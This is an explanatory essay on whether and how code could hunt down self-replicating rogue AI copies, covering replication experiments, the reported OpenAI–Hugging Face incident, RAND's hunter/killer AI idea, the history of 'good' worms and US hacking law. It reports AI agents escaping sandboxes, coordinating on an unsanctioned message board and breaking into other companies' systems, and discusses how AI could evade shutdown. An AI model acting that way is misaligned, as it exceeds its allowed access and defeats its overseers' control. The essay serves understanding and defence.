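# Commissioning code to destroy a networked AI: law, ethics and who may decide

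## The situation in which someone would want such a program

A hunting program is software that someone sends to other people's computers to find a particular program and delete it. People might want one when an AI system acts in ways that its developer and users did not intend and cannot readily stop. In the worst case, the AI has also copied itself onto many computers that the developer neither owns nor manages, so switching off one leaves the others running. A company whose machines the AI has entered, or perhaps a government, might then look for a programmer to write code that finds and removes the copies.

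Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile models. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calls a hunting program that is itself an AI "hunter/killer AI". Clark was discussing a paper on AI-driven worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. The worm in that paper was a swarm of independent replicas, and its designers concluded that a defender would find no single point of control to take offline. If nobody can shut down such a worm centrally, somebody has to stop it on the individual machines it has infected.

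A program replicates across the internet when one computer copies its files onto another and starts them. A program built to destroy a replicating AI would therefore look for files, running programs and logins. People sometimes describe the AI's "data packets" as replicating, but packets don't replicate; they are small parcels of data that network equipment passes along until they arrive.

The most important file holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Ordinary software called a harness lets the model execute commands and read the results, and a model and harness running together on a task make an agent. Agents depend on accounts, meaning the passwords, keys and subscriptions they use to reach other machines or the model itself. Below, a "copy" means one set of weights or one running agent on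 one machine, and a "host" is any computer that stores or runs a copy, whoever owns it.

### Where the model runs

Whether deletion on remote hosts would stop anything depends on where the weights are.

If agents are active across the internet but the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can end the activity by halting the runs. An agent may log in to a stranger's computer, run commands and leave files there, but the computation that determines its next step happens in the developer's data centre. A hunting program sent to the strangers' computers would remove those files and logins but leave the model running, so the agents could come back or go elsewhere.

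The developer's switch is useless against copies of an AI whose weights sit on hosts it has rented or hijacked, because each host holds everything the AI needs. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) produced such copies in a laboratory and found that they had no external dependencies once the transfer was complete. To contain an agent that spreads this way, they write, "every copy must be disabled". Deleting the copies from the hosts would therefore help contain the AI.

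Even so, deletion has limits in this arrangement. If the AI rents its hosts, the cloud company that owns them can shut them down without a hunting program. Many capable models are also open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues observed, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own host. A surviving agent could do the same after a purge. Closed commercial models are harder to spread because customers reach them only through a network interface (an API) and never receive the weights. Those weights would have to leak or be stolen before there were outside copies to hunt.

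Some malicious software also carries no model and calls one hosted elsewhere. The essay *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that would spread by copying their instructions and files while making API calls to a leading commercial model. Deleting such an agent from a host stops it, but closing the account it uses is quicker and may stop many agents at once. When agents built on the software OpenClaw multiplied early in 2026, most of them ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next* (2026), an Ars Technica article reposted by Creative Collaboration, pointed out that the two companies could therefore shut those agents down.

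That switch works less well against criminals who have spare accounts or models of their own. In November 2026 Google described a server from which an unknown operator ran automated attacks, and TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* notes that the system was linked to cloud-based and locally run models. Google also reported a trade in stolen access to commercial models, with fraudulent bills above $100,000 a day for some victims. If a provider closes one stolen account, the operator can buy another. If the software calls an open-weight model on a private server, no AI company can cut off its access, though there is still only one server to target rather than a thousand infected computers.

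### The Hugging Face incident

In the largest known case of agents acting beyond their developer's intentions, the models stayed on the developer's own computers. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Agents that it had meant to isolate reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account. For it, two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

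About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR figures cited in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Each agent worked from its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in the cloud that OpenAI uses to carry out a model's actions. From there the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. In its account, OpenAI mentions no copy of the weights on anyone else's machine. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the case to distinguish breaking in and breaking out, both of which have now happened, from full escape, which he calls hypothetical.

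Hugging Face noticed the attack first, contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company began stopping the evaluation runs that day. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. It also quarantined the weights of the internal research model that had driven most of the activity.

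OpenAI stopped the agents eight days after they first entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and 54 days after the first unintended internet access on 26 May. One of its teams had seen an agent on the message board and some forbidden internet access by late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

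A hunting program would have achieved very little. Hugging Face removed the agents from its own systems, which is about the best result that deletion on remote hosts could have produced. The agents then worked against OpenAI's internal networks from 13 to 19 July, until OpenAI stopped them. OpenAI could have ended the episode at any time but was slow to learn that it needed to. It has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The act would require developers to keep the ability to halt their most powerful systems.

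This is only limited reassurance. On 19 July, the day of the stop, the agents had just gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If agents with that kind of access had found the weights and sent them out, halting the evaluation runs would not have affected the outside copies.

### How close AI systems are to copying themselves

To run on machines that its developer does not control, an AI would have to obtain computing power, copy its files there, start them, and keep them running while the machines' owners tried to remove it. Evaluators have mostly tested these steps one at a time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes "simplified self-replication" among the skills it tracks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is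 making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

That rise is steep, but it was measured in controlled settings on simplified tasks. UK AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. It also cautions that passing every task in RepliBench, its set of replication tests, does not show that a model can replicate, though a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot.

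Air and colleagues, of the Berkeley safety group Palisade Research, combined the steps in one test in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a second computer, install a working copy of a model there and start it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 managed this in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%. API models have no access to their own weights, so these systems installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than copying themselves. Some Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of runs. All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate over all attempts was about 15%.

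In a further test, the researchers gave one instruction to a Qwen model on a machine in Canada. With no human help, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The whole sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

This evidence is limited by its targets, each of which had one easy security flaw and no defences. The agents were also following orders, so the results indicate what models can do, but not what they would try unprompted. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, comparing such test environments to "soft jelly". In the same article, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warns that the world is fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because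 it could put itself on thousands of computers.

A model's size is the most concrete obstacle to its spread. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) also says that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, but that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

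Anthropic's researchers asked in October 2026 whether small models on cheap household devices could avoid the problem. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran one model across all of them, which produced well under a word per second. They also released an AI worm into a closed network of eight simulated devices, which they had left without password protection. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the worm reached all eight in four out of five trials.

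GLM-5.2, the model that controlled that worm, takes up more than a terabyte and could not have fitted on any of the devices it infected. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each target. The experiment therefore combines two of the arrangements, since weights spread to the devices but shutting down the server that organised the spread would have stopped it. No model small enough for the devices could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

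Anthropic expects that gap to close soon. It said small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic does sell AI for cyber defence, and it based its estimate of how far a worm could spread on a single past botnet, Kimwolf, which comprised more than two million hijacked devices. Still, the jump from 6% to 81% in nine months is a reason not to rely heavily on the limits small models showed in October.

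No well-documented case of an AI sustaining and spreading itself outside a test had come to light by December 2026. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing, "We don’t yet have a full rogue replicator." In November, Google described an automated attack system that found and exploited software flaws without human intervention. A person had set it up, though, and Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that Google could infer this operator's interest in French media and education websites. The first self-spreading AI that anyone wants to destroy may well have a human owner too. The police could arrest that owner, but the owner could also release the program again after a purge.

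A person or government that wanted such copies gone would have four options. A private party could hire a programmer to delete them. Police could ask a court for a warrant to remotely access the computers running them. A head of government could order the military or an intelligence agency to act. Or the state could order the company behind the AI to shut it down, which helps only while the company still runs the model or controls the accounts the agents use to reach it.

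## How a hunting program works, and how it fails

Hiring a programmer, obtaining a warrant and calling in the army all depend on software that can do the job. A hunting program has to recognise the AI, reach the computers that hold it, delete it, confirm it has gone, and stop. The first known hunting program, Reaper, apparently succeeded. By the usual account, Bob Thomas, an engineer at the research company BBN, wrote a program called Creeper in the early 1970s. It moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a taunting message. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that left copies behind, and then wrote Reaper, which went through the network deleting Creeper.

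Reaper's task was easy. The ARPANET linked only a few dozen computers, and Creeper ran on only one type. Tomlinson knew what he was looking for, and Creeper did nothing to protect itself. A program that hunts an AI across the internet would have to search far more machines, most of them belonging to strangers, for a target that may change.

### Recognising the AI

The obvious target is the AI's weights file. A hunting program can calculate a fingerprint of any file, a short string of characters that is practically unique to its contents, and compare it with the fingerprint of the weights. This finds only exact copies, because training the model further changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. The program could instead accept files that resemble the original, but then it would start to match other people's models.

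Open-weight models create the opposite difficulty. If an escaped AI ran on one, as the copies in the test by Air and colleagues did, its weights would be identical to those of every copy that businesses and researchers use for ordinary work. The hunting program would have to identify the escaped AI by its harness, instructions or accounts, all of which are easier to alter than the weights.

Virus detection also has a theoretical limit. Fred Cohen carried out the first experiments with computer viruses in 1983, according to Alive Magazine's *Interview with Fred Cohen*. A year later, in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program is a virus. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus". The program would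 do nothing if the procedure answered "virus" and spread if it answered "not a virus", so either answer would be wrong.

Cohen concluded that scanners could not be an effective defence. He told USC Viterbi, his former engineering school, that he could always write more viruses, and that any scanner would produce endless false alarms, miss endless viruses or run forever. His proof covers all possible programs, so it rules out a perfect detector that could examine any code and tell whether it was a self-spreading AI. People can still recognise a particular AI if they already have its files.

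Even a very accurate hunting program makes many mistakes if it searches enough computers. Suppose it examines a billion machines, of which 20,000 hold the AI, and that it detects 95% of the copies and wrongly reports one in every 100,000 clean machines. It will correctly delete 19,000 copies, miss 1,000, and delete something from about 10,000 computers that never held the AI, so roughly one deletion in three will be wrong.

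The proportion of wrong deletions rises as the hunt succeeds. When only 200 copies remain among the same billion machines, the next search deletes 190 of them and makes another 10,000 mistakes. Right deletions would outnumber wrong ones at that stage only if the error rate fell below about one in five million.

Searching fewer machines would help much more. If investigators could use cloud companies' records and network logs to list a million suspect computers that included all 20,000 hosts, the original program would make only about ten wrong deletions. Investigators would then do most of the work before anyone released the program.

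### Reaching the hosts

The easiest way onto a computer is with its owner's permission. An anti-virus company can send its customers an update, and a cloud company can delete files from machines it owns. Police have reached the victims' computers in some botnets by seizing the channel the operators used to send commands. But an AI whose copies act independently may have no such channel, and many of the computers it runs on will belong to people who don't know anything is wrong. A hunting program can enter those machines only by breaking in through a security flaw, perhaps the one the AI used.

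On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A week later, an unknown person released a second worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), which entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. The security company Symantec rated Welchia's severity at 4 out of 5 and warned that it made systems unstable (Bekker, 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*).

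Much of the damage came from Welchia's search for infected machines, which sent out enormous numbers of short test messages called pings. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the worm nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs on the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. According to an article on the Information Security News mailing list, the network's contractor told reporters that technicians struggled to send out the software to remove Welchia because so little bandwidth remained. Smarter MSP, a trade blog, adds that Welchia disrupted the Navy's network even though Blaster had never infected it.

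Accounts differ on how badly the worm disrupted the network. In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Weaver (2003) passed on a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. The Navy told IT World Canada that the worm had reached only the unclassified part, and that earlier statements about taking the network offline were inaccurate. According to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003), many users lost email and internet access, but the network did not fully crash and desktop applications still worked.

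Outside the Navy, Welchia disrupted Air Canada's reservation system, so passengers queued at Vancouver airport while staff checked them in by hand. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that it also interfered with the Kentucky state computers that handle Medicaid, food stamps and child support. According to Smarter MSP, it interrupted visa processing at the State Department.

When Welchia arrived, the Navy was testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it. Route Fifty fairly concluded that the Navy should have moved faster, but an organisation with tens of thousands of computers has good reason to test a change before making it everywhere. Welchia's author made that decision for the Navy without knowing anything about its systems. A program hunting an AI could avoid Welchia's flood of pings by visiting only a list of known hosts, but its author would still know very little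 about what else those hosts were doing.

### Deleting the copies

A program with enough control of a computer can easily delete a file, but it is harder to remove everything that could bring the AI back, such as other software that restarts it or a stolen password that lets it log in again. Deletion can also destroy evidence of how the AI got in, and the owner needs that evidence to keep it out.

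A cruder method is to disable the whole machine. A programmer using the names Janit0r and The Doctor wrote BrickerBot, which broke into cheap internet-connected devices, such as security cameras, and replaced the contents of their storage with random data. In late 2016 a botnet called Mirai had used many such devices to overwhelm websites with traffic. *BrickerBot*, an article by the network security company F5, describes the programmer's aim as cleaning the internet of devices that botnets could easily take over.

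*"BrickerBot" Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017), by the security company Radware, records 1,895 attempts to destroy a decoy machine in four days. When Radware let BrickerBot attack a real camera, the camera stopped working and a factory reset did not revive it. At about that time, someone who said he was BrickerBot's author claimed to have destroyed more than two million devices. When he retired later in 2017, he claimed more than ten million, according to *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*, a Bleeping Computer article reposted by Bangladesh's government cybersecurity team, BGD e-GOV CIRT.

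Without checking whether Mirai was on a device, BrickerBot attacked those that Mirai could have taken over, so people lost cameras that had never attacked anyone. Someone hunting an AI on cheap television boxes like the ones in Anthropic's experiment might be tempted to take the same shortcut. It would be much harder to defend on a company's server or a hospital's computer, where the owner's files may be worth more than the machine.

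### How many copies have to go

Deleting many copies achieves little if the survivors replace them. Suppose the number of copies multiplies by r each day, and the hunting program then deletes a share c of them. The number left is the previous day's number multiplied by r(1 − c). It falls only if r(1 − c) is less than 1, so c must be greater than 1 − 1/r. If the copies increase by a tenth each day, deleting just over 9% of them daily is enough. If they multiply tenfold, the program has to find and delete more than 90% every day.

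If 10,000 copies double daily, r is 2 and the threshold is 50%. A program that deletes 60% of them each day reduces the number by a fifth daily, and after 42 days the expected number is below one. A program that deletes 45% each day fails because the number still grows by 10% a day, even though its operators could report thousands of deletions daily.

Even when the expected number of remaining copies is below one, there is still a fair chance that some survive. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of deletion each day, the probability that at least one is still running after 42 days is about one in three. That probability takes 59 days to fall below 1%. At the error rate in the earlier example, 42 daily searches of a billion machines would cause about 420,000 wrong deletions if each day's mistakes fell on different computers.

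How often a hunting program searches matters as much as how thoroughly it searches. In the chain of copies that Air and colleagues started in Canada, each new copy took about 54 minutes. If every copy kept up that pace, the number would double 26 times between daily searches, and the program could not realistically delete a large enough share to stop the growth. A program that searched every hour would need to delete about 54% of the copies each time to keep the number from growing. Growth outside a laboratory would be slower, because real machines have defences and an AI would run out of suitable hosts.

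A hunting program cannot delete a backup on an unplugged disk, so a single such backup can prevent the AI from being eliminated. If someone starts one copy from it after the hunt has ended, and the copies again double daily, there will be more than 10,000 of them in 14 days. If the hunt continues at 60% and the backup supplies one new copy a day, the number of copies settles at about five, so the hunt can never end.

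Ordinary viruses have returned from backups after being removed. In the late 1980s, a Macintosh virus called Scores infected its victims' backups, and several sites reported weekly reinfections for a year after cleaning their machines. For an AI built on an open-weight model, the public download site serves as a backup, and no hunting program can remove it.

### Confirming and stopping

A computer that stops responding may be free of the AI, or its owner may have switched it off. If a program misses 5% of copies on each visit, two visits would leave 0.25% only if the misses were unrelated. Usually they are related, because whatever hid a copy on the first visit will probably hide it on the second. Better evidence would come from outside the program, for instance if the AI's accounts became inactive and its characteristic network traffic disappeared.

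The hunting program then has to remove itself. Welchia's author gave it an end date of 1 January 2004, according to Smarter MSP. That was more than four months after the Navy's network slowed down. To stop a program sooner, its operators need a way to send it a command, but anyone else who learned to send that command, including the AI, could also stop it.

### The dispute over "good" viruses

Welchia spread by itself, as Blaster did, but a hunting program need not, since its operators could send it to each host from a central server. By 2003 people had long argued over whether self-spreading software could ever be a good idea, and Cohen was the best-known advocate. His *A Case for Benevolent Viruses* (1991) proposed "maintenance viruses" to do routine work such as deleting old files and checking for errors. He also imagined programs that would move around a network and recruit computers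 as needed, according to IT World Canada's *Viruses*.

Few of his colleagues agreed. People who fight malicious software generally find the idea distasteful, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and Leeches* (2008). Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, and Computer Knowledge's *Are There Good Viruses?* notes that he had not yet paid it.

Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, asked members of an online forum why they objected to "good" computer viruses. His 1994 paper, *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, groups their answers under twelve headings. Several of the objections apply directly to a program that hunts an AI. The author loses control of the program once it is spreading. Nobody can test it on every system it will reach, and if it has a fault, nobody can easily recall the copies. An attacker could alter it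 to carry something harmful. Even a program that asks permission may be dangerous, because the request could interrupt a hospital computer when a patient's life depends on it.

Bontchev paid particular attention to the "anti-virus virus", which is very close to a hunting program. Several people had written one, and users rejected them all as no more welcome than the viruses they removed. By his count, ten of the twelve objections applied to the idea. His most basic complaint was that a program that does not copy itself can do the same work without the risk.

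That complaint is weaker against an AI that is spreading quickly. The Navy's technicians had a fix for Welchia but could barely distribute it centrally through the congested network, and a fix that passed from machine to machine might have got through more easily. *Benevolent Worms*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a more encouraging simulation, in which decoy computers detect a virus and trigger an "immune system" that spreads the cure. When decoys make up 0.4% of a network of 50,000 computers, the cure stops the virus after it has infected 5% of the network, or 2,500 machines. With the same proportion of decoys on a network of 200 million, the virus infects only 0.001%, or about 2,000 machines.

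The simulation assumes that the cure works properly, which nobody can check in advance for every machine. Schneier rejects the whole approach because he thinks the problem is how a worm spreads, whatever it does on arrival. In another post, he called a proposal from Microsoft researchers to distribute software updates like worms "a stupid idea". Weaver, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the Navy's experience should be the end of "defensive worms".

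Cohen and Bontchev agreed more than the titles of their papers suggest. Cohen's maintenance virus would enter a computer only if it found a file that the administrator had put there as an invitation. Bontchev approved of requiring an invitation but thought a file name was far too easy to fake. He wanted the owner to send a digitally signed invitation, the program to prove its identity, and the administrator to be able to send it a signed order to terminate itself. His best example of a useful self-copying program was an anti-virus package that installs itself on computers logging in to a company's network. Users could refuse the package, but then they could not log in.

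Welchia and BrickerBot entered other people's devices without permission, and a program sent to strangers' computers to delete an AI would do the same. A worm can get out of control even when the network's owner consents to it. In 1982 two researchers at Xerox released a worm on the company's own network to run calculations on idle computers. Corrupted copies crashed machines across the network overnight, and the researchers gave up the experiment. Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iranian uranium centrifuges, later reached computers far from its target.

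If Bontchev is right, the best hunting program for most computers would be an ordinary anti-virus update that recognises the AI. Owners have already agreed to receive such updates, and the program would not need to copy itself onto other machines without permission. It would not reach neglected devices with no protection, where an AI would probably last longest.

### A hunter that is itself an AI

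Reaper, Welchia and BrickerBot followed fixed instructions. An AI that noticed the hunt could change its files, move elsewhere or attack the hunting program, and fixed instructions might not keep up. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer therefore considered sending another AI after it. He examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. He assumed an AI far more dangerous than anything in the 2026 tests, one that could survive without human maintainers and threatened the US government and humanity at large.

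One of his ideas, which he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would multiply on the same computers as the AI and waste processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the AI. They would need the hacking skill to enter new systems and stay there, and the ability to modify themselves faster than the AI could remove them. Ideally they would also have a built-in kill switch, but Vermeer treats that as optional, partly because the AI might discover it and use it against them. The vermin would presumably also take processing power from the owners' own software, much as Welchia accidentally used up capacity on the Navy's network.

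Hunter/killer AI would go further and remove the hostile AI from each system. It too would need advanced hacking skills. It would also have to be able to defeat an adaptive opponent with plenty of computing power, and to remain under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer takes the hacking skills for granted, since someone must already have built an AI that had them, but he doubts whether the other two requirements are compatible. A hunter that waits for human approval or works within strict limits may lose to an opponent with no such limits. If its makers remove the limits so it can win, they may release a second AI they cannot stop. Other AI systems could supervise the hunter, but their restrictions might also make it too weak.

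Vermeer suggests that a hunting program's advantage in computing power might outweigh the restrictions on it. The hostile AI would have to take computing power from scattered devices and overcome their defences, while the hunter could use whole data centres. The argument holds only if an AI's capability really does depend on how much computing power it has.

This argument is good but limited. A hunting AI with more computing power can examine more suspicious files and plan more carefully, which would raise the share of copies it deletes. It still cannot open a disconnected disk, and it may not be able to enter a machine if the hostile AI fixed the machine's security flaws after getting in. The hostile AI might also have plenty of computing power if it had stolen accounts with a cloud company.

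If the hunter's weights stayed in a data centre and it worked on distant hosts by remote commands, its owner could also halt it as OpenAI halted its agents, though the owner would have to notice the trouble sooner than OpenAI did. A hunter that carried its weights from host to host would lack even that safeguard, and if it went wrong, someone would have to hunt it too.

The conflict between strength and control is also less severe against a weaker target. A closely supervised hunter, or even a conventional program, might cope with the AI systems that copied themselves in the 2026 tests. No public test has shown a hunter/killer AI defeating any spreading AI. Vermeer calls the idea highly speculative, but he thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two global options in his paper.

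### Nuclear pulse and internet shutdown

Exploding a nuclear weapon high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Each explosion has a strong effect over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-clad building without windows would reduce the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The attack could cripple the power supply people would need for their own response, and other nuclear states might mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate.

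Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very damaging, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete. More than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables connect its networks, along with private links and satellites. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. The United States might find it easier to attack the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. That system depends on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters there. Without them, most lookups would fail after about a day, but this would hamper people more than a capable AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly.

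A shutdown would also leave every existing copy where it was. It would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for the copies to coordinate, but people would then have to remove them without the internet. Vermeer suggests that AI tools could attack the copies first and governments could cut connections afterwards. The order matters because a hunting program also needs the network.

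## Whether a private person or company may hire a hacker to do it

Suppose a freight company in Ohio finds copies of an AI on its servers. Its staff delete them, but within hours new copies arrive from other people's computers. The operations director then pays a freelance programmer $200,000 to write a program that finds and deletes the AI, and to release it on 3,000 machines that the company has traced through its network logs. The program deletes the AI from 2,900 of them, most of which belong to households and small businesses that knew nothing about the AI or the attempt to delete it. On one machine, the program also wrecks a dental clinic's booking system, and the clinic loses a week of appointments.

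Under US federal law, the programmer and the company have almost certainly both committed crimes. The damage to the clinic makes their position worse, but they would be guilty without it because the 2,900 successful deletions are also offences.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Subsection (a)(5)(A) makes it an offence to knowingly transmit a program or command and thereby intentionally cause damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, explain that "protected computer" covers essentially any device connected to the internet. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, according to *Trump Administration Signals Greater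 Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, a client briefing from the law firm WilmerHale (Olsen, Geltzer and colleagues, 2026). An AI's weights are data, so deleting them counts as damage even if nothing else on the computer changes.

Prosecutors only have to show that the programmer intended the damage, and deleting files was the whole purpose of his program. He might say that he meant no harm, but his reason for deleting them is his motive, which is not part of the offence. Someone who burns a neighbour's diseased orchard to save the others in the valley still intends to burn it. BrickerBot's author, who said he was cleaning up the internet, would have had the same problem in court.

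Even if his conduct meets the definition of the crime, a good motive may still help him, because prosecutors can decline to bring a case and a judge can consider motive in sentencing. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. That policy covers people who look for or correct security flaws in ways designed to avoid harm, so it would be hard to apply to someone who deleted files from thousands of strangers' computers.

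The programmer deliberately entered the clinic's computer without permission. Other parts of subsection (a)(5) cover damage that results from such an entry even when, as with the clinic's bookings, the damage was unintended.

A first offence of intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison if it affects ten or more computers within a year or causes losses of at least $5,000. The programmer affected 290 times as many computers as the first threshold requires. The maximum is higher if someone dies, as Doyle notes in *Cybercrime*, a Congressional Research Service overview, and rises to life imprisonment if the offender caused the death knowingly or recklessly, as he might by sending an untested program to a hospital.

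The freight company never accessed the strangers' computers itself, but subsection (b) punishes conspiracy and attempt as it does the completed offence. The contract would be the prosecution's best evidence, and prosecutors could charge the director who signed it as well as the company. They could charge everyone involved even if police arrested the programmer the night before the release. The company would have a defence if it had honestly believed that the owners had agreed, but it would struggle to explain why it had supplied a list of addresses from its own logs.

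Under subsection (g), people who suffer damage or loss can sue, though the loss must usually reach $5,000. The clinic could claim its lost income, but a household that spent $50 on resetting a television box would find it harder to sue alone. Victims can sue even if a friendly prosecutor declines to bring charges. The programmer may also be unable to collect his fee, because courts generally refuse to enforce a contract to commit a crime. A promise by the company to pay his legal costs could fail for the same reason.

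State laws add separate offences, and Cooper and colleagues list examples from New York, California and Virginia. Olsen and colleagues also warn that federal privacy law restricts access to other people's electronic communications, which a program searching through files might open.

### Whether a government contract would protect them

Subsection (f) exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. If the FBI rather than the freight company had hired the programmer, he could argue that his work was the FBI's activity.

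Cooper and colleagues write that no court has decided whether that argument works for a contractor. They think a court would be unlikely to protect a company acting without government direction. Even a contractor who persuaded a court that he was acting for the FBI would have to show that the activity was lawfully authorised. An agency that needs a warrant to enter a computer cannot avoid the requirement by paying someone else to enter it.

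The US government has nevertheless built a programme on this exemption. The presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 12 August 2026) allows vetted American companies to spy on foreign criminal groups and to disrupt or destroy their systems. Each company must sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. One official from each department must review every operation and approve it in writing beforehand, and the departments may require a bond of at least $1 million. Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, points out that the programme relies on the untested reading of subsection (f).

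The freight company's hunt would not fit the programme. Its targets must be foreign groups that commit cybercrime, which could include a ransomware gang that runs an AI but probably not an AI that nobody controls or one that escaped from an American laboratory. The location of the computers running the AI is a bigger obstacle. A participating company must stop and notify the government if it finds it has unintentionally targeted a computer in the United States or one under an American's control, so software deleting copies from 3,000 mostly American computers would have to stop almost at once. Any operation aimed at an American must first get whatever court approval the law requires.

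Companies that qualify still face financial risks. A contractor may share the government's immunity from lawsuits, but Olsen and colleagues advise companies to get explicit government instructions for every step so they can prove they acted under its direction. The government generally cannot promise unlimited compensation, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not approved. An exception covers "unusually hazardous" risks, but the rules don't define the term, and agencies have mostly applied it to areas such as nuclear work and weapons.

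A secret or oral assurance, such as a phone call from a White House aide saying that nobody will prosecute, protects a programmer much less than a contract does. Cooper and colleagues advise companies not to rely on such informal assurances, which also have no effect on state or foreign law. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so the next president's appointees may decide whether to prosecute.

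One case may help the programmer's defence. In 1971 Howard Hunt, a White House aide, recruited men to burgle the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the source of the Pentagon Papers leak. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned two of the burglars' convictions because they might reasonably have believed that Hunt had the power to authorise the break-in. Most courts since then have required the official to have actually had that power. In those courts, the programmer could not rely on instructions from an aide who had no lawful power to order the hunt.

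### British law and the Budapest Convention

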